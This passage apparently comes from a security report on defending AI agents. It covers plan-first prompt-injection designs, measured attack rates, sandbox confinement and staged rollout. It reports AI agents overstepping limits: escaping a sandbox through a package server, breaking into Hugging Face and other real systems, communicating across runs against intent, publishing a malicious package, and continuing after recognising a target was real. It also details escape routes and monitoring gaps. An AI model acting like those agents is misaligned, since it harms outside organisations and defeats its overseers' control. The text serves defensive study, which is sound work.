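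CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is an early and influential design of this type. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading, and adds labels that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

Suppose an office manager, Nadia, asks her assistant to find the new caterer's address in Tom's email and send the caterer the company's delivery guide.

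1. The planning model receives Nadia's request and nothing else. It writes a short program with four steps: fetch Tom's latest email, extract the caterer's address, fetch the guide, and send the guide to that address. The model has not seen the email, so nothing in the email can add a step.
2. An ordinary program called the interpreter runs the plan. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes Tom's email to the reading model, which has no tools. If hidden text in the email tells this model to forward Nadia's mailbox, the worst it can do is return a wrong or misleading answer.
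4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. The address came from Tom's email. The guide came from the company's files, and anyone may read it. The labels stay with the values through later steps, and neither model can change them.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call. It allows the guide to go to the caterer. If Nadia had asked for a price list that only staff may read, it would refuse.

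The labels are necessary because a fixed plan can still leak data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, asks the reading model to write a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. Hidden text in the email makes the reading model quote the notes in its reply, so the agent sends them to the attacker while following its plan exactly. With labels, the reply would inherit the restriction on the notes, and a policy could stop the agent from sending it.

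*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) connects this design to non-interference, the property from the 1980s described earlier. In its email example, the policy requires the subject and body to come from trusted sources, but allows the recipient's address to come from an untrusted email. If a message passes the check, no change to the untrusted email could have altered the message's subject or body. The guarantee doesn't cover the address, so if someone had planted a false one in Tom's email, Nadia's assistant would send the guide to the wrong person. The policy would still ensure that this person received only a document anyone may read.

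### What a fixed plan gives up

A plan can reveal information that labels on data do not cover. Suppose the plan is to answer a stranger "busy" if Nadia's notes mention redundancies, and "free" otherwise. Neither word is secret, but a stranger who knows the rule can tell from the answer whether the notes mention redundancies. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this by also labelling values according to the conditions that led to them. More values then carry restrictions, so the policy is also likely to refuse harmless actions more often.

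A more serious drawback is that some tasks cannot be planned before reading the data. If Nadia asks her assistant to do whatever Tom's email requests, the planning model cannot work out the steps because they are in the untrusted email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of such designs. Many ordinary requests take this form, such as fixing the fault described in a support ticket or following a supplier's instructions for returning goods. Nadia could read the email herself and write a specific request, but then the assistant saves her less work.

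The design is also difficult to apply to agents that use a computer through its screen. A policy can be applied directly to a command to send a file to a particular address, but a command to click at a certain point on the screen can't be assessed without information about what is displayed there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* also describes an attack on plans that contain alternatives, which it calls branch steering. For example, a plan might allow the agent to buy from a second shop if the first has run out of stock. A false out-of-stock notice on the page could then divert the order to the second shop, even though every step was in the approved plan.

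Later designs restrict what the reading model can return. *SPA* (2026), which deals with agents that work across several requests, gives the reading model one question and the relevant data, but not the rest of the plan, and requires it to reply in a set format. For example, a field that accepts only a date can't hold a paragraph of private notes.

Somebody also has to write a policy for each tool and make sure the labels are accurate, as with the meeting-scheduling agent described earlier. A policy that blocks too much could overwhelm Nadia with approval requests.

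These designs suit work with predictable steps. A script could do much of that work, but the reading model can also find an address or a date in ordinary prose. For less predictable work, companies combine defences. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses filters, marks untrusted text and writes instructions that better resist attack. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which controls the flow of information in a similar way to CaMeL.

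### Measured rates for current models

Many of the published figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to attack AI models. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, using 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for those on Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. The number of successes rose steadily throughout the competition as attackers kept finding attacks that worked.

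These rates do not measure how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on the success rate of attacks that get only one turn. AI companies also helped fund and design the competition.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, and developers now use attacks from it to test new models. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for its own and other companies' models, and OpenAI's system card gives figures for two OpenAI models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve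 Higher Scores* report results from Gray Swan's own tracker.

| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
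| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two results that differ by seven percentage points, probably because the companies used different attacks or settings. This is a reason not to rank models whose results are close together. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for such differences to explain.

Nemotron is an open-weight model, so its result matters to organisations that run such models on their own computers to keep data in-house. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Organisations that use open-weight models therefore have more reason to remove one of Willison's three conditions altogether.

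Claude Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attempts, and attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. At the single-attempt rate, about 20 of 10,000 hostile messages would succeed if all were as good as those in the test. If attempts were independent, the chance of a success within 15 would be 3.0%, higher than the measured 2.0%. Some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, in which case extra attempts help mainly on the easy ones.

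An agent's vulnerability also depends on the type of work it does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%.

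Which of two models resists attacks better can depend on the test. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5, at 2.0% against 5.9%. In a browser test without safeguards, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. An organisation choosing a model for a web-browsing agent should therefore look for results from browser tests.

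Companies' tests with their own attack tools tend to give lower figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77% of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's later figure for GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%. However, OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in training as well as testing, so Astra may have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red's style of attack.

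Most of these figures describe models in test scenarios, not complete products with their own permissions and checks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week competition, also run by Gray Swan, that pays people to attack agents as companies deploy them. Its results should be more useful to a buyer, although they won't cover the connectors the buyer adds.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

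David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because models have no inherent distinction between instructions and data. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that the confused-deputy problem is part of how it works rather than a mistake in one program. He thinks a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a suitable use for a language model. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of all language models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

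The best evidence on the other side comes from the same article, which reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards in place. That is a large improvement, but it does not prove that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes in 129 about one time in 20. Real attackers also look for whatever the tests missed rather than choosing attacks at random.

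Another fair reply is that defences need not stop every attack, since companies let employees read email even though people also fall for deceptive messages. But agents differ from employees in two important ways. Thousands of organisations may run the same model, so an attack that works on one may work on many. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several families of models. An agent may also read and act on hundreds of messages before anyone notices a problem.

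Supporters of designs like CaMeL can argue that a system may be secure even if its models are not. If the plan is written before the agent reads any email, text in an email cannot add a step to it, however persuasive. For tasks that fit the design, this removes one kind of attack, whereas training only makes it less likely. An email can still supply false data, as with the caterer's address, and the labels and policies can still contain mistakes.

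David C fears that organisations will repeat the history of SQL injection. Databases became a core part of many websites before most developers had dealt with the flaw. Attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of leaks. SQL injection is now rare, and a plan-first design might one day become a similar default for agents. But the fix for SQL injection let websites keep their existing functions, while a fixed plan makes an agent give up tasks that depend on following instructions in what it reads, including some that people most want agents to do.

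## Confining an AI agent to a closed environment

An agent that has to experiment, such as one looking for faults in software, cannot follow a fixed plan, so it needs a sandbox instead. More than 50 years ago, computer scientists identified the main difficulty of building a sandbox.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, such as a company that calculates its taxes with a rented program. The program has to read the company's accounts, so the company cannot deny it access and must instead stop it from passing the accounts to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. Unlike a calculation error, which produces wrong results, a leak generally leaves no sign.

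The simplest way for a program to leak data is to write it to a file that the program's owner opens later. A program can also leak data through the amount it bills. If it can charge any amount from $0.00 to $10.23, each bill has 1,024 possible values and can carry 10 bits, so 26 bills could carry a 256-bit encryption key. Or it could vary its load on the computer while another program measures the changes in speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

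To rule out every leak, a confined program would have to keep no data between runs and call no other program. Lampson considered this impractical, since even opening a file involves a call to the operating system. He proposed a weaker rule called transitivity, under which the customer must either trust any program that a confined program calls or confine it too. The customer should also control what goes into channels such as the bill, for instance by agreeing the price in advance. If that takes too many resources, the customer can limit how much information a channel can carry and accept a small leak.

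It is hard to know which programs deserve that trust. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and the systems that run AI agents are far more complex than his.

An agent's sandbox has to contain actions as well as data, but the transitivity rule still applies. If an agent can call a server that has internet access, the agent is confined only as long as the server does not forward its requests.

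### The layers of a sandbox

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to look for security flaws in a copy of its payment software. The agent will run commands, install programs and attack the copy, so the bank should use more than one barrier to confine the agent.

The innermost layer is usually a container, which gives the agent's programs their own files and hides the rest of the machine from them. All the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, is harder to escape from but uses more memory and starts more slowly. The bank can put the container inside a virtual machine, so a program that breaks out of the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

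The network layer controls which destinations the virtual machine can reach. Its rules belong on separate equipment, because a program that takes over the virtual machine can change any rule stored inside it. Restricting credentials adds another layer, because an agent that gets past the other layers can do less harm if it has no key that works on a real system.

These layers are much weaker if one permitted route passes through all of them. Suppose the container, the virtual machine and the firewall each fail in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run out of a million. The bank then adds a server with internet access, from which the agent can download packages, the ready-made components that most software depends on. All three layers let the agent's requests through to this server. If agents can get the server to forward requests to the internet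 in one run out of 100, the chance of an escape rises to about 1%, however good the three layers are.

Every service allowed into a sandbox for convenience becomes part of its boundary. Besides package servers, common examples are services that look up internet addresses, collect logs or fetch web pages. For each one, the bank should find out what the service can reach, what an agent can store in it and which credentials it holds. Storage matters because one agent can leave material in a shared service for another to find, even if their sandboxes are otherwise separate.

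### Building the sandbox

The bank should block all outbound traffic by default and allow only the destinations that the task needs. Leaving a necessary destination off the allowlist stops the agent's work and makes the mistake obvious, whereas nobody may notice that a dangerous destination is missing from a blocklist until the agent uses it.

Each allowlist entry should be as narrow as possible. An entry for a public code-hosting site lets the agent reach every account on that site. If the agent finds a password for one of those accounts, it can send data there and the allowlist won't block it.

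An agent can work without a live internet connection if it has a fixed copy of the software packages it needs. At a bank, for example, staff might list the packages that the payment software uses, perhaps 400 of them, and download a specific version of each on a separate machine. After checking the packages, they move them to a server with no internet access, which the agent can read from but not write to. If the agent needs a package that isn't in the copy, it has to stop and ask for it. Staff also have to update the copy from time to time.

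Real credentials should stay out of the sandbox. A copy of working software often includes its settings files, which may hold keys to the live payment system or the bank's cloud account. The bank should search for these keys and replace them with false ones that work only inside the copy. It should also replace customers' records with invented ones.

The systems that the agent attacks should have names that nobody outside can own. An invented name ending in .com may belong to a real company, but internet standards reserve a few endings, including .test and .invalid, that nobody can register. If the agent looks for an invented bank at one of these addresses and the sandbox's own directory fails, the request leads nowhere. The same precaution applies to package names and email addresses in documents written for the exercise.

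Reserved names make an exercise less realistic, and a model that detects a test may behave differently. The bank could instead register a realistic name and leave it unused, which costs a few dollars a year.

When the agent finishes, it saves its findings in a folder, and a person collects them after the sandbox has stopped. Deleting the sandbox after each run satisfies Lampson's requirement that a confined program retain no information between runs, provided no shared service has kept a copy.

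### Testing the boundary from inside

To find out what an agent could reach, the bank has to test the connections from inside the sandbox, using the same settings that the agent will have. A network diagram shows only the intended design, which may differ from what was built.

A short script can do most of this. It tries to reach several outside destinations, both by name and by numerical address, including a server that the bank runs elsewhere to record any connection. If the sandbox has five kinds of machine, and the script tries eight destinations with four protocols from each, it makes 160 attempts. With a limit of five seconds per attempt, it finishes in under 14 minutes. The run should not start if any attempt succeeds.

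The script should also run on the machines that the agent is supposed to break into. Once the agent controls one, it can use any of that machine's connections, so testing only from the agent's own container would miss part of the boundary.

A broken script would also report that nothing was reachable. To check for this, the bank can briefly open one route while no agent is running and confirm that the script finds it.

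Permitted services are harder to test because a script can try only the misuses its author thought of. A skilled tester, or another AI agent under close supervision, can look for others. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident described below that it is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. Such tests are worth repeating because, as OpenAI explains, several seemingly unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap.

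### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had run the evaluation without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the models' full abilities.

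Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. The agents could install packages from a server inside the company instead of from public package sites. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory software and had internet access to fetch packages.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described this arrangement as "a highly isolated environment", which was more accurate for the containers than for the package server. The technical report traces the problem to 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. OpenAI had blocked its internet access without noticing that this made the task impossible. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May.

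Agents in separate runs had also begun to communicate through the server, although OpenAI meant them to work independently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw signs of both problems in late May. The leaders who dealt with the server in July did not know about the communication or understand its significance.

OpenAI received another warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected scanning on the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, and they kept using it until 4 July, when their activity made the server unavailable.

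OpenAI then discovered the intrusion and took the server offline. It removed the credential that the agents had shared, blocked the flaw they had used, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Evaluations resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt server. On 8 July, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through the rebuilt server.

OpenAI emphasises that this flaw was previously unknown, but some staff had known since May that agents could reach the internet without permission, and by 5 July the company knew that agents had taken over the server. A server with no internet access would have closed this route whatever flaw the agents found, known or unknown. Willison (2026) reports that JFrog's release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities, so repairing them one by one was unlikely to be enough.

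### What the agents reached and what stopped them

The agents were looking for answers to the evaluation and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed on the public internet, and used these along with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its production servers. They also obtained internal credentials and copied four private collections of code.

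In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the evaluation and a related one. OpenAI separately found that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services.

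None of this improved their scores. According to OpenAI's summary, most of the agents had already worked out the answer from material online. They continued because they believed the marking software would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not.

Difficult tasks made the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A sandbox designer can give agents less reason to look for a way out by removing impossible tasks, or by letting agents report that they are stuck without losing marks.

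Some of the barriers around the agents worked. On 9 July, an agent took over the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so it had to go through the package server. Agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure, so the isolation between that customer and the rest of the service had worked.

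Agents changed a private copy of some source code at Hugging Face, but the change never reached the live software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets and says its published packages were clean. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. But on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers and reached stored passwords and keys.

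Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It announced the incident on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, and linked that activity to the break-in the next day.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI initially blocked all outbound traffic from its research containers and later removed Artifactory from that environment. Under the new design, high-risk code has to run in a virtual machine behind two independent sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and the other around the larger group of computers it runs on. OpenAI is also adding safeguards to stop an agent or a compromised service from changing these controls.

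OpenAI no longer allows high-risk work "direct or transitive Internet access", a phrase that echoes Lampson's name for his rule. The one exception is a service that supplies stored copies of internet material, which high-risk work may use if a particular job requires it. Other research may fetch live material through the same service, case by case. In May, agents used an earlier web-fetching service to create material on Hugging Face as well as read it. The new controls are stricter, but this service is now part of the boundary and needs to be tested as thoroughly as the containers.

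The agent's instructions can also reduce the danger. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its agents the instructions and surrounding software that it supplies with Codex, its programming product. These agents attacked systems outside the exercise less than 1% as often as agents with the simpler research instructions. Such instructions take little effort to add, but they are only advisory, as they were at PocketOS.

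Stricter confinement also has drawbacks. OpenAI said in July that its emergency controls would slow research, and an agent without access to current documentation or new packages will fail at some legitimate work. For most tasks, a stored copy of the necessary material is a reasonable compromise. Live access is easiest to justify in tests that try to predict how an agent will behave on the real internet. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk.

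### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, models broke into real systems belonging to a total of three organisations.

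All six were exercises in which the model had to break into a machine at a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. The environment came from Irregular, a company that helps AI developers run evaluations. Anthropic believed the environment was closed and told Claude so in its instructions. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had ordinary internet access, so the models did not need to exploit any flaw to get out. Neither company knew about the access until the review.

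In the first incident, the invented company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real website and broke into it in four runs. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop.

The second incident began with an invented document instructing new employees to install a particular package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public store of packages for the programming language Python, so Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious one. It stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely checks new packages, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The model had considered whether it was on the real internet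 but wrongly decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

In the third incident, an unreleased model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's web application and stopped when it later concluded that the company was real.

A request to any public website from the machines involved would have revealed the open connection. OpenAI's containers would have passed the same test, because their direct access was blocked. If one company supplies the environment and another runs the agent, they should agree on the test and review the results together, since each may assume the other has closed the connection.

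Anthropic's instructions probably made matters worse. A model that has been told it has no internet access has a reason to treat any website it reaches as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope. A list of those systems is easy to write, and unlike a statement that the model has no internet access, it remains correct even if the network is misconfigured.

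Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. That is a fair description of the open connection, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a system was real. The account is Anthropic's own, although the company was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

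### What four incidents can show

McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, concludes from both companies' disclosures that long-established security practice still determines the outcome. The details of the two disclosures differ.

| Incident | Intended boundary | Actual connection | What was reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | No internet access; packages from an internal server | The package server, which had internet access | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems; accounts on other services | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
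| Claude Opus 4.7 | No internet access | Open internet through a misconfiguration | One company's credentials and live data | Anthropic, in its later review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No internet access | Open internet through a misconfiguration | 15 systems that ran a malicious package; further systems at a security company | PyPI's automatic checks removed the package; Anthropic found the break-in later |
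| Unreleased Claude model | No internet access | Open internet through a misconfiguration | One company's web application | The model recognised a real target and stopped; Anthropic found the run later |

Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went undiscovered for roughly three months. An agent's operator therefore cannot count on the owner of the other system to report an escape.

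The table cannot show how often confinement fails, because the total number of sandboxes behind these four failures is unknown. Companies do not announce when an agent stays in its sandbox, which makes confinement look less reliable than it is. Some failures may also be missing from the table because nobody has found them, since Anthropic discovered its three only by reviewing old records. Any such gaps would have the opposite effect. Lowenstein, a law firm, cautions that two companies' disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, though they do show that the risk is more than hypothetical.

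In one group of 141,006 runs, Anthropic's review found six with break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a team that carried out 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in. But four of the six came from the same evaluation, so the rate depends heavily on how many evaluations had a similar fault. A team could see anything from no break-ins, if all its environments were closed, to several in a week, if one was badly configured. The rate also comes from hacking exercises run without the usual safeguards, so it is a poor guide to agents doing routine work such as matching invoices.

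How the agents got out is more informative than how often they did. Of the agents in the table that reached the internet, one group went through a permitted service and the others used connections that nobody had closed. None had to defeat a container, a virtual machine and a firewall in turn. A team with only a day to check a sandbox should therefore spend the first hour trying to reach the internet from every machine inside it, and the rest of the day finding out what each permitted service can reach.

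## Testing in stages, monitoring, stopping and undoing

An organisation can find out how an agent will treat live records by granting it permission to change them in steps, watching each step and keeping a way to reverse it. A sound sandbox does not show this. The company with 30,000 invoices and 12 clerks, for example, wants an agent to compare invoices with purchase orders, put doubtful ones on hold and eventually release them for payment.

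### Six stages of access

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies advise plant operators to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on a more realistic non-production system, and only then on the live one. Crude simulations come first because they are quick to run and change. An office can follow the same order and divide live use into further steps.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving on | Sign for going back |
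|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Handles invented invoices, some forged or contradictory | It finishes ordinary cases and asks about impossible ones | It invents a purchase order to make a match |
| Copy of the system | Works in a copy of the finance software with invented data | Every command has the effect that the team predicted | A command has an unexpected effect, or reaches the live system |
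| Read-only use | Reads live invoices and records what it would have done | Clerks working separately reach the same decisions in an agreed share of cases | It opens records that its task does not need |
| Proposals | Drafts holds, which a clerk enters | Later checks find few errors in accepted proposals | Clerks accept proposals that are plainly wrong |
| Limited writing | Places up to 20 holds a day on small invoices | Enough clean runs for the error rate that the company can tolerate | It tries to exceed a limit, or a supplier finds a wrong hold first |
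| Wider access | Handles larger invoices and releases holds | Random checks stay clean | The model, tools or task change, or an alert fails |

The read-only stage takes little effort, but it cannot show the consequences of the agent's own actions. For example, if the agent places a real hold, the supplier may send an angry email, which the agent then reads.

The proposal stage has a different weakness. If clerks accept everything, a bad agent will have the same low rejection rate as a good one. The company can check for this by slipping in a few wrong proposals and counting how many the clerks catch.

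The company should fill in the last two columns before the trial starts, because a team that has spent three months on an agent will find reasons to excuse a failure. After one wrong hold, the agent might go back to only making proposals, but if it opens the payroll, it should lose live access until someone has repaired the permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also advise keeping earlier versions, so that operators can go back to one that worked.

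### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent does something harmful with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For large N the solution is close to 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the bound is about 1%, so 10,000 similar runs could still produce about 100 harmful actions. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the trial cannot show that.

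| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful actions in 10,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses this calculation to argue against giving an agent more freedom after a fixed count of ten successes. Even after about 600 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.5%. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 unattended actions would fail five times on average and have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

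If one of the 300 runs causes harm, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Once someone has fixed the fault, the count should restart from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

Testing cannot show that the rarest harms are rare enough. If the company could tolerate a wrong payment only once in 100,000 runs, it would need about 300,000 clean test runs, which would take four years at 200 a day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalises this limit: for any cap on the number of roughly independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. For such harms, the finance system should refuse the action outright.

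These figures assume that later runs resemble the trial. Suppose foreign-currency invoices make up 1% of the trial and the agent mishandles half of them. Its error rate is then 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a mistake. If the company later takes on overseas suppliers and foreign-currency invoices rise to 20% of the total, the same agent will get one run in ten wrong, which is ten times the bound.

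A new model version, another connector or a rewritten tool description can have a similar effect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore advise testing with different tools, models and levels of autonomy, and with and without other agents. They also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

Runs may not be independent either. Three hundred near-identical invoices from ten suppliers may amount to little more than ten trials, for which the bound is 26%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* adds that if a reviewer rejected the bad cases, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer. The company should consider this before using proposal-stage results to justify letting the agent write.

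### What to log and who may write it

When something does go wrong, staff need to reconstruct each action. For a hold on invoice 4071, a useful log entry would contain:

| Part of the entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent, its model version, and Maria, for whom it acted | Shows whose authority the agent used |
| Data read | Invoice 4071, its purchase order and one supplier email | Shows what might have misled the agent |
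| Action | The exact command and its time | Separates what the agent did from what it reported |
| Approval | The clerk who agreed, or the rule that allowed it | Shows whether anyone looked |
| Result | The invoice's status before and after | Lets staff put the old status back |

The agencies also want operators to log changes to an agent's privileges and its use of memory. They acknowledge that such logs grow large and repetitive. Leaving the text of the documents out of the logs protects confidential data and saves space.

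The finance system and the connector should write these entries to a separate server on which the agent has no account. Otherwise a hidden instruction could lead the agent to erase the evidence, or an agent told to free disk space might delete the log. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

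An agent's own summary of its work is worth keeping separately from the system's logs and checking against them. Paul Cragg of NormCyber told ITPro that if an agent says it ran the tests or left the database alone, the logs should prove whether that is true. A mismatch between the summary and the logs is a good reason for an alert.

### Setting alerts

Some events should raise an alert the first time they happen, such as an attempt to reach the log server, the use of a credential that nobody issued to the agent, or a connection to a destination outside the allowlist.

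Others need a threshold. If the agent places an average of ten holds a day, and they occur independently, an alert set at more than 15 holds a day would go off about 12 times in a 250-day working year with nothing wrong. Set at more than 20, it would go off about once in two and a half years. Real holds come in clusters, because one supplier's pricing error can affect dozens of invoices, so the company should set its threshold using records from the read-only stage.

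An alert based on volume won't go off if an agent places one wrong hold every day. Someone has to check a sample of the holds to catch these errors. If five of the week's 50 holds are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 93% chance of including at least one.

Each alert also needs a named person and an agreed response. Zack Korman of the security company Embroidery told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs before the Hugging Face break-in and still missed what its agents were doing. A monitoring tool did flag the agents' scanning in June, so this is slightly unfair, but the staff on call let the run continue. A rule that scanning always stops the run would have meant they didn't have to make that decision.

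### How many requests a person can judge

If a company prefers to have someone approve every action beforehand, careful checks could take longer than a clerk's working day. Opening an invoice and comparing it with the order might take three minutes, so if the agent makes 200 requests a day, the checks would take ten hours. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take 100 minutes, about a fifth of the clerk's day, but 30 seconds is barely enough to read the request.

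People also tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which is called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers found this bias in aviation with older kinds of automation, and its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test on AI agents. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do programming work with Claude Code, which asked them to approve its commands. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A clerk who handles 200 requests a day would review 150 of them after the first 50.

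Anthropic published the study to support replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also reports that people approve 97% of requests in ordinary use, but that alone proves little because most commands are harmless.

Independent research found a similar but less stark pattern. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those that went beyond instructions, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since many people would be happy for an agent to phone the airport and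 confirm a flight. But 35% of these participants let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Another 35 of Yan's participants set rules in advance. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who decided on every action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent brought to them. Participants risked none of their own money or files in the simulation, so these rates may not hold at work.

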